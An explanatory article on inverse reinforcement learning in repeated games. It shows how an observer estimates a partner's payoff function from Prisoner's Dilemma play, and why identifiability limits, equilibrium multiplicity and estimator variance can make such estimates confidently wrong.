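# Inferring another agent's reward function from observed play in repeated games, and why the estimates can be confidently wrong

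## The problem: reading a partner's rewards from its actions

A reward function is the set of numbers that specifies how much an agent gains from each combination of actions in a game; economists call these numbers payoffs or utilities. An observer estimates another agent's reward function by watching its moves. The observer usually plays in the game too, and the agent it watches is called its partner, whether that agent cooperates or cheats. Economists make such estimates when they use bids to work out what an advertising slot is worth to a bidder, and engineers make them when they want a machine to learn a task from a demonstration. The estimates are easy enough to compute, but an observer can become almost certain of one that is false.

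### The example game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example of a conflict between what is good for each player and what is good for both. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The partner's points are shown below. The game is symmetric, so the observer's points follow the same pattern.

| | Observer cooperates | Observer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner cooperates** | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
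| **Partner defects** | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S. The partner earns more by defecting whatever the observer does. The extra amount, called the payoff gap, is 2 if the observer cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the observer defects (1 instead of 0). If both players defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Many writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S, which holds here (3 against 2.5), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

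In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that play with a known last round differs from play of indefinite length, and that a player can treat indefinite play as if future payoffs were discounted at a fixed interest rate. Game theorists now write this as a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a point earned next round counts as δ points today, and a point earned the round after that counts as δ².

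In a repeated game, players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, so a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last action. Always-defect defects in every round. Against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates earns 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while a player that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating therefore earns more than always defecting whenever δ is above one half. For example, the totals are 30 and 14 when δ = 0.9, but 3.75 and 5.25 when δ = 0.2.

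This already makes it harder to infer a partner's rewards from its actions. A patient partner with the payoffs in the table may do best to cooperate for a hundred rounds with tit-for-tat, and will do best to defect for a hundred rounds against always-defect. Its behavior changes because the other player's strategy is different, even though its own reward function is the same in both cases.

### What the observer sees

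After each round the observer knows both actions and its own points. It does not see the partner's payoffs, what the partner expects the observer to do next, how much the partner cares about later rounds, or how the partner uses all this to choose an action.

An observer can know the full table of points and still not know the partner's rewards, because points need not be what the partner wants. Suppose the partner counts each point that the observer earns as w points of its own. Against a cooperating observer, defection is then worth 5 (the observer gets nothing) and cooperation is worth 3 + 3w, so the payoff gap is 2 − 3w. The gap is 2 for a partner that cares only about its own points (w = 0) and −1 for one that cares equally about both players' points (w = 1), so the second partner would rather cooperate even in a single round. The observer has to infer these final valuations, which include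 everything the partner cares about.

The partner's method of choosing actions is a different kind of unknown, because the observer has to assume one before it can start estimating rewards. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) present methods for estimating two players' payoffs from their behaviour. Each method starts from a stated assumption about what the players are doing, for example that they maximise their combined payoff, or that neither could gain by switching strategy alone. They hold that the observer must know which assumption is right, since it cannot tell from the actions alone.

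### Predicting actions and estimating rewards

An observer that only wants to predict its partner's next move may not need to know the partner's rewards. If the partner has defected in all twenty rounds so far, the observer can predict from that count alone that the partner will defect in the twenty-first, and it will probably be right.

The count of defections stops being useful when the payoffs change. Suppose the observer, which has cooperated throughout, now offers the partner 3 extra points for every round in which the partner cooperates. If the partner's payoff gap was 2, the offer lowers it to −1 and the partner should cooperate. If the gap was 6, the offer lowers it to 3 and the partner should keep defecting. Twenty defections are unsurprising in either case, so the observer cannot tell from the count which partner it has met, but it could from an estimate of the gap.

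*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) gives offering incentives as one reason to infer players' rewards. Someone who knows what the players want can design the game so that rational play leads to the outcome the designer wants. The paper also mentions wanting to understand an agent with which one has to compete or cooperate. An observer that wants to treat its partner well also needs some estimate of the partner's rewards to weigh the partner's losses against its own gains.

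The other main reason to infer a partner's rewards is to predict its behaviour in a new game, which Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) call transfer in *Computational Rationalization*. If the partner's utilities depend on features of the outcomes, such as points or travel time on a road, and a different game has the same features, utilities learned in the first game can forecast behaviour in the second. Rewards are also more compact than a full strategy, which has an entry for every history. Learning each entry separately could take an enormous amount of data, but a handful of reward numbers may generate them all. But the benefit depends on learning the right rewards. Fu and colleagues found that rewards learned naively from one set of players could produce undesirable behaviour when an agent pursued them against different players.

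### The softmax choice rule

To get from actions to rewards the observer needs a rule that runs the other way, from rewards to actions. The simplest candidate is that the partner always takes the better-paid action. That rule is brittle: a single cooperative move, perhaps a slip, would rule out every positive payoff gap at once. Most work therefore allows for error, and the commonest way of doing so is the softmax rule, which economists call the logit rule. For a given action of the observer, let $u_D$ be the partner's payoff from defecting, $u_C$ its payoff from cooperating, and $g = u_D - u_C$ the payoff gap. Then

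$$P(\text{defect}) = \frac{e^{\beta u_D}}{e^{\beta u_D} + e^{\beta u_C}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}.$$

The choice precision β measures how reliably the partner picks the action with the higher payoff. At β = 0 the partner chooses either action with equal probability, whatever the payoffs. As β grows without limit, the chance of a mistake approaches zero. For values in between, the odds of defection are $e^{\beta g}$ to one, so they rise exponentially with the gap g. With β = 1, a partner with the payoffs in the table defects against a cooperating observer (gap 2) 88% of the time and against a defecting observer (gap 1) 73% of the time. With β = 3, the first figure rises to 99.8%. Mistakes are rarer when they lose the partner more payoff, which seems a reasonable first guess about many choosers.

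McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought rules of this family into game theory. In their model, each player chooses with error and expects the others to do the same, and in equilibrium those expectations match how the players actually choose. As the errors in the logit version shrink to zero, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching strategies alone. They fitted the model to data from various laboratory games by maximum likelihood, which means picking the parameter value that makes the recorded choices most probable.

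The formula uses the payoffs of a single round. A far-sighted partner would compare totals that include future rounds, as in the tit-for-tat calculation above, so the observer would have to replace $u_D$ and $u_C$ with those totals. The next calculation assumes the partner considers only the current round.

### One update by hand

Suppose the observer thinks the partner cares either only about its own points (payoff gap 2) or equally about both players' points (payoff gap −1). Before play starts, the observer gives each possibility a probability of one half, which is its prior. It assumes the partner follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The observer then cooperates for three rounds and sees the partner defect each time.

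The likelihood of a candidate is the probability it gives to the actions the observer saw. A partner with gap 2 defects with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. A partner with gap −1 still defects by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. If the choices in different rounds are independent, the likelihoods of three defections are the cubes of these numbers, 0.683 and 0.019. Bayes' rule then multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the observer's probabilities after seeing the evidence.

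| Defections seen | Likelihood if gap is 2 | Likelihood if gap is −1 | Posterior probability of gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.072 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.683 | 0.019 | 97% |

Three defections have moved the observer from even odds to 35 to one in favor of the selfish candidate, but this result depends on the observer's assumptions as well as the partner's moves. An observer that began by giving the selfish candidate only a 10% chance would end at 80% instead of 97%. The assumed choice precision matters even more. If the observer assumes a much less precise partner, with β = 0.2, each defection is weak evidence, since such a partner makes either move nearly half the time. The same three defections then yield odds of about 2.4 to one, or 70%, starting from an even prior.

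The posterior also assigns probability only to the listed candidates. Bayes' rule divides all the probability between gap 2 and gap −1 even if the partner is a program that has no payoffs and was written to always defect. With a longer list that includes larger gaps, such a partner comes to look strongly rewarded for defecting, an error covered in a later section.

### Where the problem comes from

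Economists studied a related problem well before computer scientists did. In the field of revealed preference, they study a consumer who buys different bundles of goods over time, and each purchase adds an inequality that the consumer's utilities must satisfy. The modern version comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward, with the rewards supplied by the programmer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem and inferred the reward function from optimal behaviour, either to help a machine acquire a skill from an expert or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's whole policy (its action in every situation); the third works from a finite number of observed sequences. All three face what Ng and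 Russell called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. As a heuristic, they preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem the Bayesian form of the update above, with a prior over rewards and a likelihood for the actions.

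All this concerned one agent in an environment with no aims of its own. Lin and colleagues use financial markets to show the limits of that assumption. When there are many traders, an observer can treat the crowd as background noise around any one of them, but when a few dominate, each has to consider the others' strategies. In a game, the best action depends on what the other players do, so Waugh and colleagues replaced optimality with regret, the amount a player could have gained by switching actions. They looked for predictions under which the players would have no more regret than in the observed play, whatever their true utilities were, and chose the one that assumed least beyond this. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, showed that if the observer knows the structure of the game and the players are in equilibrium, a computer can efficiently find utilities that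 explain their behaviour for most of the standard families of games. When the structure is also unknown, the problem is in general NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Kuleshov and Schrijvers ruled out the all-zero answer by requiring the utilities to add up to one. *What game are we playing?* (2018) combined this line of work with the softmax rule and learned utilities from actions alone in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

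By the late 2010s, the computation worked reasonably well, but uniqueness was still a problem. Fu and colleagues point out that a single observed equilibrium is compatible with infinitely many games, including ones that differ nontrivially.

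## What actions can and cannot reveal about payoffs

If a partner considers only the current round, even unlimited data would give an observer just two useful frequencies: how often the partner defects when the observer cooperates, and how often it defects when the observer defects. These two frequencies cannot determine the five unknowns the observer has to estimate, which are the four payoffs T, R, P and S and the choice precision β.

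Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. To see what is identified here, suppose the partner follows the softmax rule exactly and knows which action the observer is about to take, perhaps because the observer announces it.

### Payoff gaps multiplied by precision

For a payoff gap g, the logarithm of the softmax odds of defection is

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{defect})}{P(\text{cooperate})} = \beta g.$$

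The observer can calculate the left-hand side from the frequencies, once for each of its own actions. This gives it the product βg, but not β or g separately. All three partners below defect 88% of the time when the observer cooperates and 73% of the time when it defects. The last column shows how often each partner would defect if the observer cooperated and made the earlier offer of 3 extra points, assuming a point is worth one unit of reward to the partner.

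| Precision β | Gap if observer cooperates | Gap if observer defects | Defection rate after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | almost 0% |

The observer learns that both payoff gaps are positive and that one is twice the other, because β cancels out of their ratio. If the partner never errs, the observer learns only that both gaps are positive.

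A method that reports a definite size for the rewards must therefore get it from something other than the actions. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues required the absolute values of the reward parameters to add up to one. Lin and colleagues included a preference for larger rewards in the objective of their method for correlated equilibrium. These conventions are reasonable, but an observer that forgets the analyst chose them will mistake the size of the estimated rewards for the strength of the agent's motives.

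The problem also affects methods that estimate precision and rewards together. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) fits a model in which each player responds to the other's last action by the softmax rule, and each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome. The paper tests this on simulated data from a game of Chicken, in which each driver wants to go but they crash if both do. The true weights lay between 0.3 and 0.7. The average error in the weights was 0.155 with 500 observations, 0.433 with 1,000 and 0.131 with 2,000. The fitted precision was 0.5 for both players with 500 observations, 2 for both with 1,000, and 0.5 and 1 with 2,000. The paper explains that high precision makes the fit more sensitive to sampling noise. That may be right, but precision and weights enter the formula only as a product. Unless something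 else fixes the size of the weights, multiplying the precision by four and dividing the weights by four leaves the fit unchanged.

### Two partners that play alike

Knowing β would not be enough to determine the payoffs either. If the partner receives an extra amount k whenever the observer cooperates, T and R both rise by k and the gap T − R stays the same. Likewise, adding an equal amount to P and S leaves P − S unchanged. These amounts cannot affect the partner's choice in a single round, because it receives them whether it cooperates or defects.

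We can compare the partner from the example game with another, the loner. The loner's payoffs are the standard ones, minus 4 whenever the observer cooperates.

| | Standard partner | Loner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner defects, observer cooperates (T) | 5 | 1 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | −1 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 1 |
| Partner cooperates, observer defects (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Gap if observer cooperates (T − R) | 2 | 2 |
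| Gap if observer defects (P − S) | 1 | 1 |

The gaps are equal, so at any given precision the two partners defect equally often in every situation. But the standard partner prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection by 2 points, while the loner prefers mutual defection by 2 points. The loner's payoffs therefore don't form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The data therefore don't show how much the partner values the observer's cooperation. When the observer switches from defecting to cooperating, a defecting standard partner gains 4 points, a defecting loner gains nothing, and a cooperating loner loses 1 point. An observer needs to know this value whether it wants to treat its partner well or threaten it with defection. The payment in the previous table, by contrast, would work equally well on both partners because it changes the gap directly.

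An observer can remove the ambiguity by assuming more about its partners. Suppose it assumes that every partner values its own points plus w times the observer's points, as in the earlier example. The gaps are then 2 − 3w against cooperation and 1 − 4w against defection, and two frequencies determine both w and β. For instance, a partner that defects 84.6% and 64.6% of the time has log-odds of 1.7 and 0.6, which fit only w = 0.1 and β = 1. But if this observer meets a loner with β = 1, it calculates w = 0 and concludes that it has met an ordinary selfish player. More data will make it more confident in this conclusion, and it will be wrong by 4 points about what its own cooperation is worth to the loner.

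### What a single equilibrium shows

So far the partner has known the observer's action before choosing. If both move at once and the observer cooperates with a fixed probability q, a softmax partner responds to the average gap $q(T - R) + (1 - q)(P - S)$. The observer then has only one equation for the two gaps, $T - R$ and $P - S$, instead of two. At q = 0.5 and β = 1, the standard partner defects 82% of the time because its average gap is 1.5. A partner with gaps of 5 and −2 has the same average and defects just as often, even though it would rather cooperate against a defector, as in Chicken. The observer could not tell these two partners apart from any amount of play at q = 0.5.

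Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version. They note that a reward function has an entry for every combination of the players' actions, while a player's strategy has an entry only for each of its own actions. Observed play therefore gives the reward for each action, up to a constant, averaged over the other player's actual behavior.

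One example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do well if both hunt stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. In this example, the game is symmetric, and the hunters have known but different precisions and choose stag 78% and 89% of the time. Since both hunters have the same payoffs, their strategies give two equations. Solving them shows that stag pays about 3 more than hare if the other hunts stag, and hare pays about 1 more than stag if the other hunts hare. An observer who knows both strategies and both precisions exactly can therefore recover both payoff gaps, even with simultaneous moves, but not the four payoffs themselves.

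Perfectly rational players reveal less. If both hunters always choose stag, the observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. Each hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit such play, and both describe games with a different strategic structure from the original. If both players always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the observer learns that P is at least S, but nothing about T or R.

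Fu and colleagues describe this as recovering one row of the payoff table, the row for what the other player was doing. Their own method estimates each player's reward while holding the others at their observed behaviour, so the estimated reward does not depend on what the others do. When they applied it to Chicken, a game in which players try to avoid making the same choice, the learned rewards fit the observed play but were those of a cooperative game.

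The other estimator from Aguirre Salazar and colleagues has a related limit. It assumes a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player and no player gains by disobeying. In the 2 × 2 games they cover, the set of these equilibria depends on a player's payoffs only through the ratio of that player's two gaps. The estimator worked well on simulated Chicken data from such an equilibrium, with the average error in the weights falling from 0.133 with 500 observations to 0.084 with 2,000. But it requires that neither player has a dominated action, meaning one that gives a lower payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. Cooperation is dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the estimator can't be used for that game. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium there, whether the gaps are 0.1 or 100.

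### How published methods respond

One response is to look for predictions that are reliable whatever the true utilities are, instead of trying to find those utilities. Waugh and colleagues do this with the regret condition described earlier. The condition must hold for each of infinitely many possible sets of utility weights, but they prove that this is equivalent to satisfying a finite set of linear constraints. Many predictions usually satisfy the constraints, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

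The method was tested on a simulated game in which seven drivers each choose one of four routes home, giving over 16,000 possible outcomes. It came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while simply counting how often each outcome occurred needed about 10,000 to overtake it. The game was then changed in four ways, for example by adding a highway or an eighth driver. The method's prediction error, measured by log-loss, was between 2.97 and 3.48 in the changed games, compared with roughly 2.7 for the true distribution of play and 6.8 for guessing uniformly.

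This is good evidence that an observer can predict behaviour in a new game without having identified the utilities. The method's features already included things the drivers cared about, such as travel time and fuel, which helped. The calculation also produces a utility estimate, but a constant set by the analyst limits its size. Waugh and colleagues advise making the constant at least as large as the true utilities, whose size the analyst does not know, and offer a rough substitute calculated from the observed game.

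Freihaut and Ramponi prefer to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the play, which they call the feasible set. For an estimate to be good, every reward in the true set needs a counterpart in the estimated set that leads to nearly equilibrium play in the true game. The reverse must also hold, or a method could succeed by listing every possible reward function. They considered shrinking the set by keeping only rewards that fit all the equilibria of the original game, but computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. For an observer choosing how to treat its partner, a set seems more useful than a single estimate, because a set containing both the standard partner and the loner at least shows that the observed play doesn't settle which one the partner is.

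Payoffs can be recovered exactly when the rules of the game supply the missing information. Fu and colleagues point to auctions, where bids identify the bidders' valuations under mild assumptions. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a losing bidder in the usual auction model gets zero whatever the others bid, so the payoffs contain no unknown amount that depends only on the others' actions. The price is in money, which sets the scale.

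Freihaut and Ramponi found another case, a zero-sum game in which each player's reward is the sum of one term for its own action and one for the opponent's. Whatever a player gains from the opponent's action, the opponent loses, so the opponent's choices reveal the term that the player's own choices don't. If the precisions are known, play then identifies the rewards up to a constant. The example game is not zero-sum, because both players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, and its rewards don't split into separate terms, because the partner's gap depends on what the observer does.

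Fu and colleagues also propose testing whether an observer has understood a reward function by checking that the estimate gives the correct value for the best payoff the agent can reach against each possible opponent. They suggest that the natural way to pass this test is to watch the same agent play different opponents, which a later section covers. In single-round play, this would reveal both gaps but would not separate the loner from the standard partner. Against a cooperating opponent, both get their best payoff from the same action, though it is 5 for one and 1 for the other.

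### A partner that looks ahead

The loner can be mistaken for another type of partner only when the partner ignores the future. If the observer's next action depends on what the partner does now, the partner's choice also reflects how much it wants the observer to cooperate.

Two rounds are enough to show this. The observer announces that it will cooperate in the first round, and will cooperate in the second only if the partner cooperated in the first. Suppose the partner believes this, never errs, and has a discount factor δ of 0.9. It will defect in the last round in any case. If the standard partner cooperates first, it earns 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, and if it defects first it earns 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9, so it cooperates. For the loner the totals are −0.1 and 1.9, so it defects. In general the partner cooperates in the first round only if

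$$\delta (T - P) \geq T - R.$$

The left-hand side contains T − P, the amount a defecting partner gains from the observer's cooperation, which single-round play could not reveal.

However, the observer has to know δ and what the partner believes. Suppose the standard partner thinks there is only an even chance that the observer will keep its word, and otherwise expects defection in the second round. The expected future gain from cooperating is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8, less than the 2 points it gives up now, so the partner defects just as the loner does. The observer cannot tell from this defection whether the partner distrusts it or is indifferent to its cooperation.

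*Identification of payoffs in repeated games* (Lee and Stewart, 2016) shows how much repetition could reveal in principle to an analyst who knows a player's best-response correspondence, which lists the player's best replies to every strategy the other might use. In a one-shot game, this permits only limited conclusions about payoffs. If the game repeats often enough and the players are patient enough, then under a weak condition it determines the payoffs completely, apart from the choice of zero and unit. This would distinguish the standard partner from the loner, since no change of zero and unit turns 5, 3, 1, 0 into 1, −1, 1, 0.

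No real observer has such a list. *How much can we identify from repeated games?* (Abito and Chen, 2021) objects that it would have to include the player's actions after every possible history, including those that never occur. A record of play contains only one history per game.

### Many equilibria, weak conclusions

Assuming that both players are in equilibrium is one way to make up for what a record of play leaves out, but in repeated games it is a weak assumption. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2024, lecture slides) explains that players can reward or punish each other for past actions, which creates equilibrium outcomes that a single round does not have. An observer can infer less about a given set of payoffs from any one outcome when those payoffs can support more outcomes.

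If one player always defects, the other's best reply is to defect in every round too. Mutual permanent defection is therefore an equilibrium at every discount factor, even for two very patient players who would both much prefer mutual cooperation. A player who sees its partner defect in such a game cannot conclude that the partner places little value on cooperation, since the partner may be defecting only because it expects defection.

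Abito and Chen work out what an observer can infer about payoffs by assuming equilibrium play. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets 2, a lone cooperator gets −1, and mutual cooperation pays an unknown amount α between 0.5 and 2. They assume subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' strategies are in equilibrium after every possible history, but they don't assume which equilibrium the players chose. If the observer sees mutual cooperation, the future reward for cooperating must outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, this implies that α is at least 0.73.

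That rules out less than a sixth of the possible range, and the result gets weaker as the players become more patient. Abito and Chen's formula implies that from δ = 0.6 upwards, mutual cooperation is compatible with every value of α. Mutual defection excludes nothing at any discount factor. Without a theory of how players select an equilibrium, knowing how often a pair of actions occurs is no more informative than knowing whether it ever occurs. These bounds are not the tightest possible, as Abito and Chen acknowledge, and other sources of variation in the data could narrow them. *Empirical Framework for Two-Player Repeated Games with Random States* (Szydłowski, 2023) also leaves the choice of equilibrium open and obtains a set of possible parameters instead of a single value.

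A longer record of play may not reveal much more about players' payoffs. Pęski (2014), in *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting*, studied games in which players know their own payoffs but not each other's. He showed that, for a large class of these games with very patient players, equilibria in which players reveal information only finitely many times can come close to the payoffs of any equilibrium. In these equilibria, observers learn nothing new about players' payoffs from their actions after some point.

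### Predicting play without knowing payoffs

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a much more optimistic theorem about prediction. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. It starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best reply to what it believes. The main condition is that these beliefs must not rule out anything that can actually happen. This holds if each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are using. Under this condition, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

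If a partner always defects, there is a limit to how slowly an observer can learn to predict it. Suppose the observer initially gives always-defect a probability of 1%. Then the probability it assigns, before play begins, to any run of defections must be at least 1%. This probability is the product of its round-by-round forecasts, so every round in which it gives defection less than a 90% chance multiplies the product by less than 0.9. Since 0.9 to the power 44 is below 1%, there can be at most 43 such rounds, even if the game goes on forever.

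The observer can make these forecasts without estimating the partner's payoffs, and making them does not give it an estimate. The theorem covers only forecasts along the path that play actually takes. The observer may not learn what the partner would have done after a history that never occurred, which is where the standard partner and the loner differ once they look ahead. If the observer and its partner settle into mutual defection, each predicts the other perfectly, but neither finds out how the other would respond to sustained cooperation. The observer could test this by cooperating for a while, but it would lose a point in each round that the partner kept defecting.

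## How the variance of a reward estimate behaves

Even when a payoff gap is identified, an observer can only estimate it from a finite record of play. In the simplest case, the partner considers only the current round and follows the softmax rule, its choices in different rounds are independent, and the observer knows the choice precision β. The estimate's error then has a short formula and is largest for the most predictable partners.

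### The error in one payoff gap

Take n rounds in which the observer played the same action, and let p be the share of those rounds in which the partner defected. Solving the softmax rule for the gap gives the maximum-likelihood estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The share p has a standard error, or typical distance from its long-run value, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A small change in p changes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ by $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ times as much. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by β gives

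$$\text{SE}(\hat g) \approx \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The table uses β = 1 and 100 rounds. The last column shows how many rounds the observer would need to reduce the error to 0.20.

| Defection rate | Estimated gap | Standard error | Rounds needed for an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2,525 |

The error grows because large gaps all produce nearly the same behaviour. A partner with a gap of 0 defects half the time and one with a gap of 2.3 defects 91% of the time, so a few dozen rounds will usually separate them. Gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 are just as far apart, but a partner with the smaller gap cooperates about once in 100 rounds and one with the larger gap about once in 1,000. The observer has to wait for these rare cooperative moves to tell the two partners apart, so it can be sure that the gap is positive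 long before it has a good idea of the size.

The estimate for a predictable partner depends on very few moves. If the partner defects 98 times in 100 instead of 99, the estimate falls from 4.6 to 3.9. If the partner defects 49 times in 100 instead of 50, it falls by only 0.04.

The standard error of 1.0 in the last row is only approximate. A 95% interval built from it runs from 2.6 to 6.6, while one calculated directly from the likelihood runs from about 3.1 to 7.5, because the data are stronger evidence against small gaps than against large ones. A partner that defects 99% of the time also has a 37% chance of never cooperating in 100 rounds, in which case the formula gives no finite estimate. The next section discusses this problem.

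Statisticians usually describe this in terms of Fisher information, which measures how sensitively the choice probabilities respond to the parameter. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains this for softmax choices, and *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) gives the formula for any number of actions. With two actions and the payoff gap as the parameter, the information is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ per round, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total across rounds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that plan ahead. For these agents, the information in a recorded sequence is proportional to the variance of how much better the chosen actions were than the agent's average. That variance is zero if the agent never varies its action.

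A very erratic partner is uninformative too. If the gap is 2 and the observer watches 100 rounds, the standard error is about 1.0 for β = 0.2, 0.31 for β = 1 and 0.67 for β = 3. At β = 0.2 the partner's choices hardly depend on its payoffs, and at β = 3 it rarely makes the mistakes that would show how large the gap is.

Published guarantees also weaken or fail when some actions are rarely or never played. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, estimate payoffs in zero-sum games from the logarithms of ratios between action frequencies. They prove that the squared error falls in proportion to one over the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. But the margin they need for a reliable confidence set includes a term that grows with the inverse square of the rarest action's probability. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025),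 in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, assume that every action's probability stays above some fixed minimum, which is false for a player who always defects.

### The observer's own actions decide where the data fall

The partner has two payoff gaps, and each round gives information about only one. Suppose the observer cooperates in 90 rounds and defects in 10, and the partner defects 70% of the time in both cases. With β = 1, the estimate is 0.85 for both gaps, but the standard error is 0.23 for the gap against cooperation and 0.69 for the gap against defection. The observer can be fairly sure that the first gap is positive. The 95% interval for the second runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, so the partner might well prefer to cooperate with a defector.

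An even split of the 100 rounds would have given an error of 0.31 for each gap, but an observer rarely chooses its actions to get an even split. If it plays tit-for-tat against a partner that cooperates 95% of the time, it will defect in about five of 100 rounds and learn almost nothing about how the partner treats a defector. An observer that always defects gets no data on the gap against cooperation, however long it plays.

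Liao and colleagues formalize this condition for their zero-sum games. They write the payoffs as a weighted sum of known features and use the action frequencies to derive linear equations for the weights. If the players do not explore their actions enough, there are too few independent equations to determine the weights.

### Rounds that are not independent

The formula treats every round as independent evidence. So does the usual likelihood, which *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines as the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices. The observer can react to earlier rounds without undermining this assumption, as long as the partner's choice depends only on the observer's current action. The assumption causes problems when the partner's choices depend on its own earlier ones.

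Suppose the partner defects 90% of the time in the long run but tends to repeat its last move, so that consecutive moves have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the observed defection rate is then about (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times as large as it would be with independent rounds. The standard error of the estimated gap triples, from 0.33 to 1.0, and the 100 rounds give only as much information as about 11 independent ones. Negative correlation reduces the variance. A partner that strictly alternates defects in exactly half of any even number of rounds, so its estimated gap is always 0.

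The observer cannot detect any of this from the count of defections. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about repeated games in which players check each other's action frequencies in batches of rounds. A player can reorder its actions within a batch to increase its payoff and still pass the check. An observer also has to look at the order of the moves, for instance by comparing the partner's defection rate after a defection with its rate after a cooperation.

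*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) gives valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on inferred rewards, without assuming a particular form for the reward function. The sample size is the number of independent trajectories, each a complete record of one agent acting over time, so 100 rounds with one partner in a repeated game count as one trajectory. The theory would therefore suit an observer with records of many separate matches with similar partners better than one that has played a single long match.

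### A partner that changes

If the partner's rewards change during play, the estimate may not match them at any point. Suppose the payoff gap is 3 for the first 50 rounds and −3 for the next 50. With β = 1, the defection rates are 95% and 5%, which average to 50%. The observer estimates a gap of 0 with a standard error of 0.20, as it would for a partner that was indifferent throughout. The estimate can also differ from the average gap. If the gap is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, the overall defection rate is 74%, which gives an estimate of 1.05 instead of 2.

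Drift of this kind is a realistic concern. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fits payoff parameters to language models in repeated games and has to let those parameters vary with the number of rounds left and with how far the opponents depart from the cooperative action. The update rules come partly from the models' written reasoning, which may not reliably describe how they choose, but the fitted trajectories at least give a reason not to assume constant payoffs.

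A common remedy is to give recent rounds more weight. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that keeps a running average of its own rewards, adding a fraction τ of the newest reward to 1 − τ of the old average, and uses it to infer how cooperative its opponent is. The same kind of average can track a defection rate. With τ = 0.1 it is about as precise as a plain average of 19 rounds, so at a defection rate of 90% the standard error of the gap is about 0.76 and does not shrink as the game continues. A smaller τ reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect changes in the opponent's behavior.

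### Three things called uncertainty

When an observer reports a gap of "2.2, give or take 0.33", the 0.33 could be a standard error, which is meant to approximate how much the estimates would vary if the same partner played the same 100 rounds many times. It could also be the width of the posterior after a single run, or it could reflect doubt about the model itself, such as whether β is really 1 or whether the partner follows a softmax rule at all.

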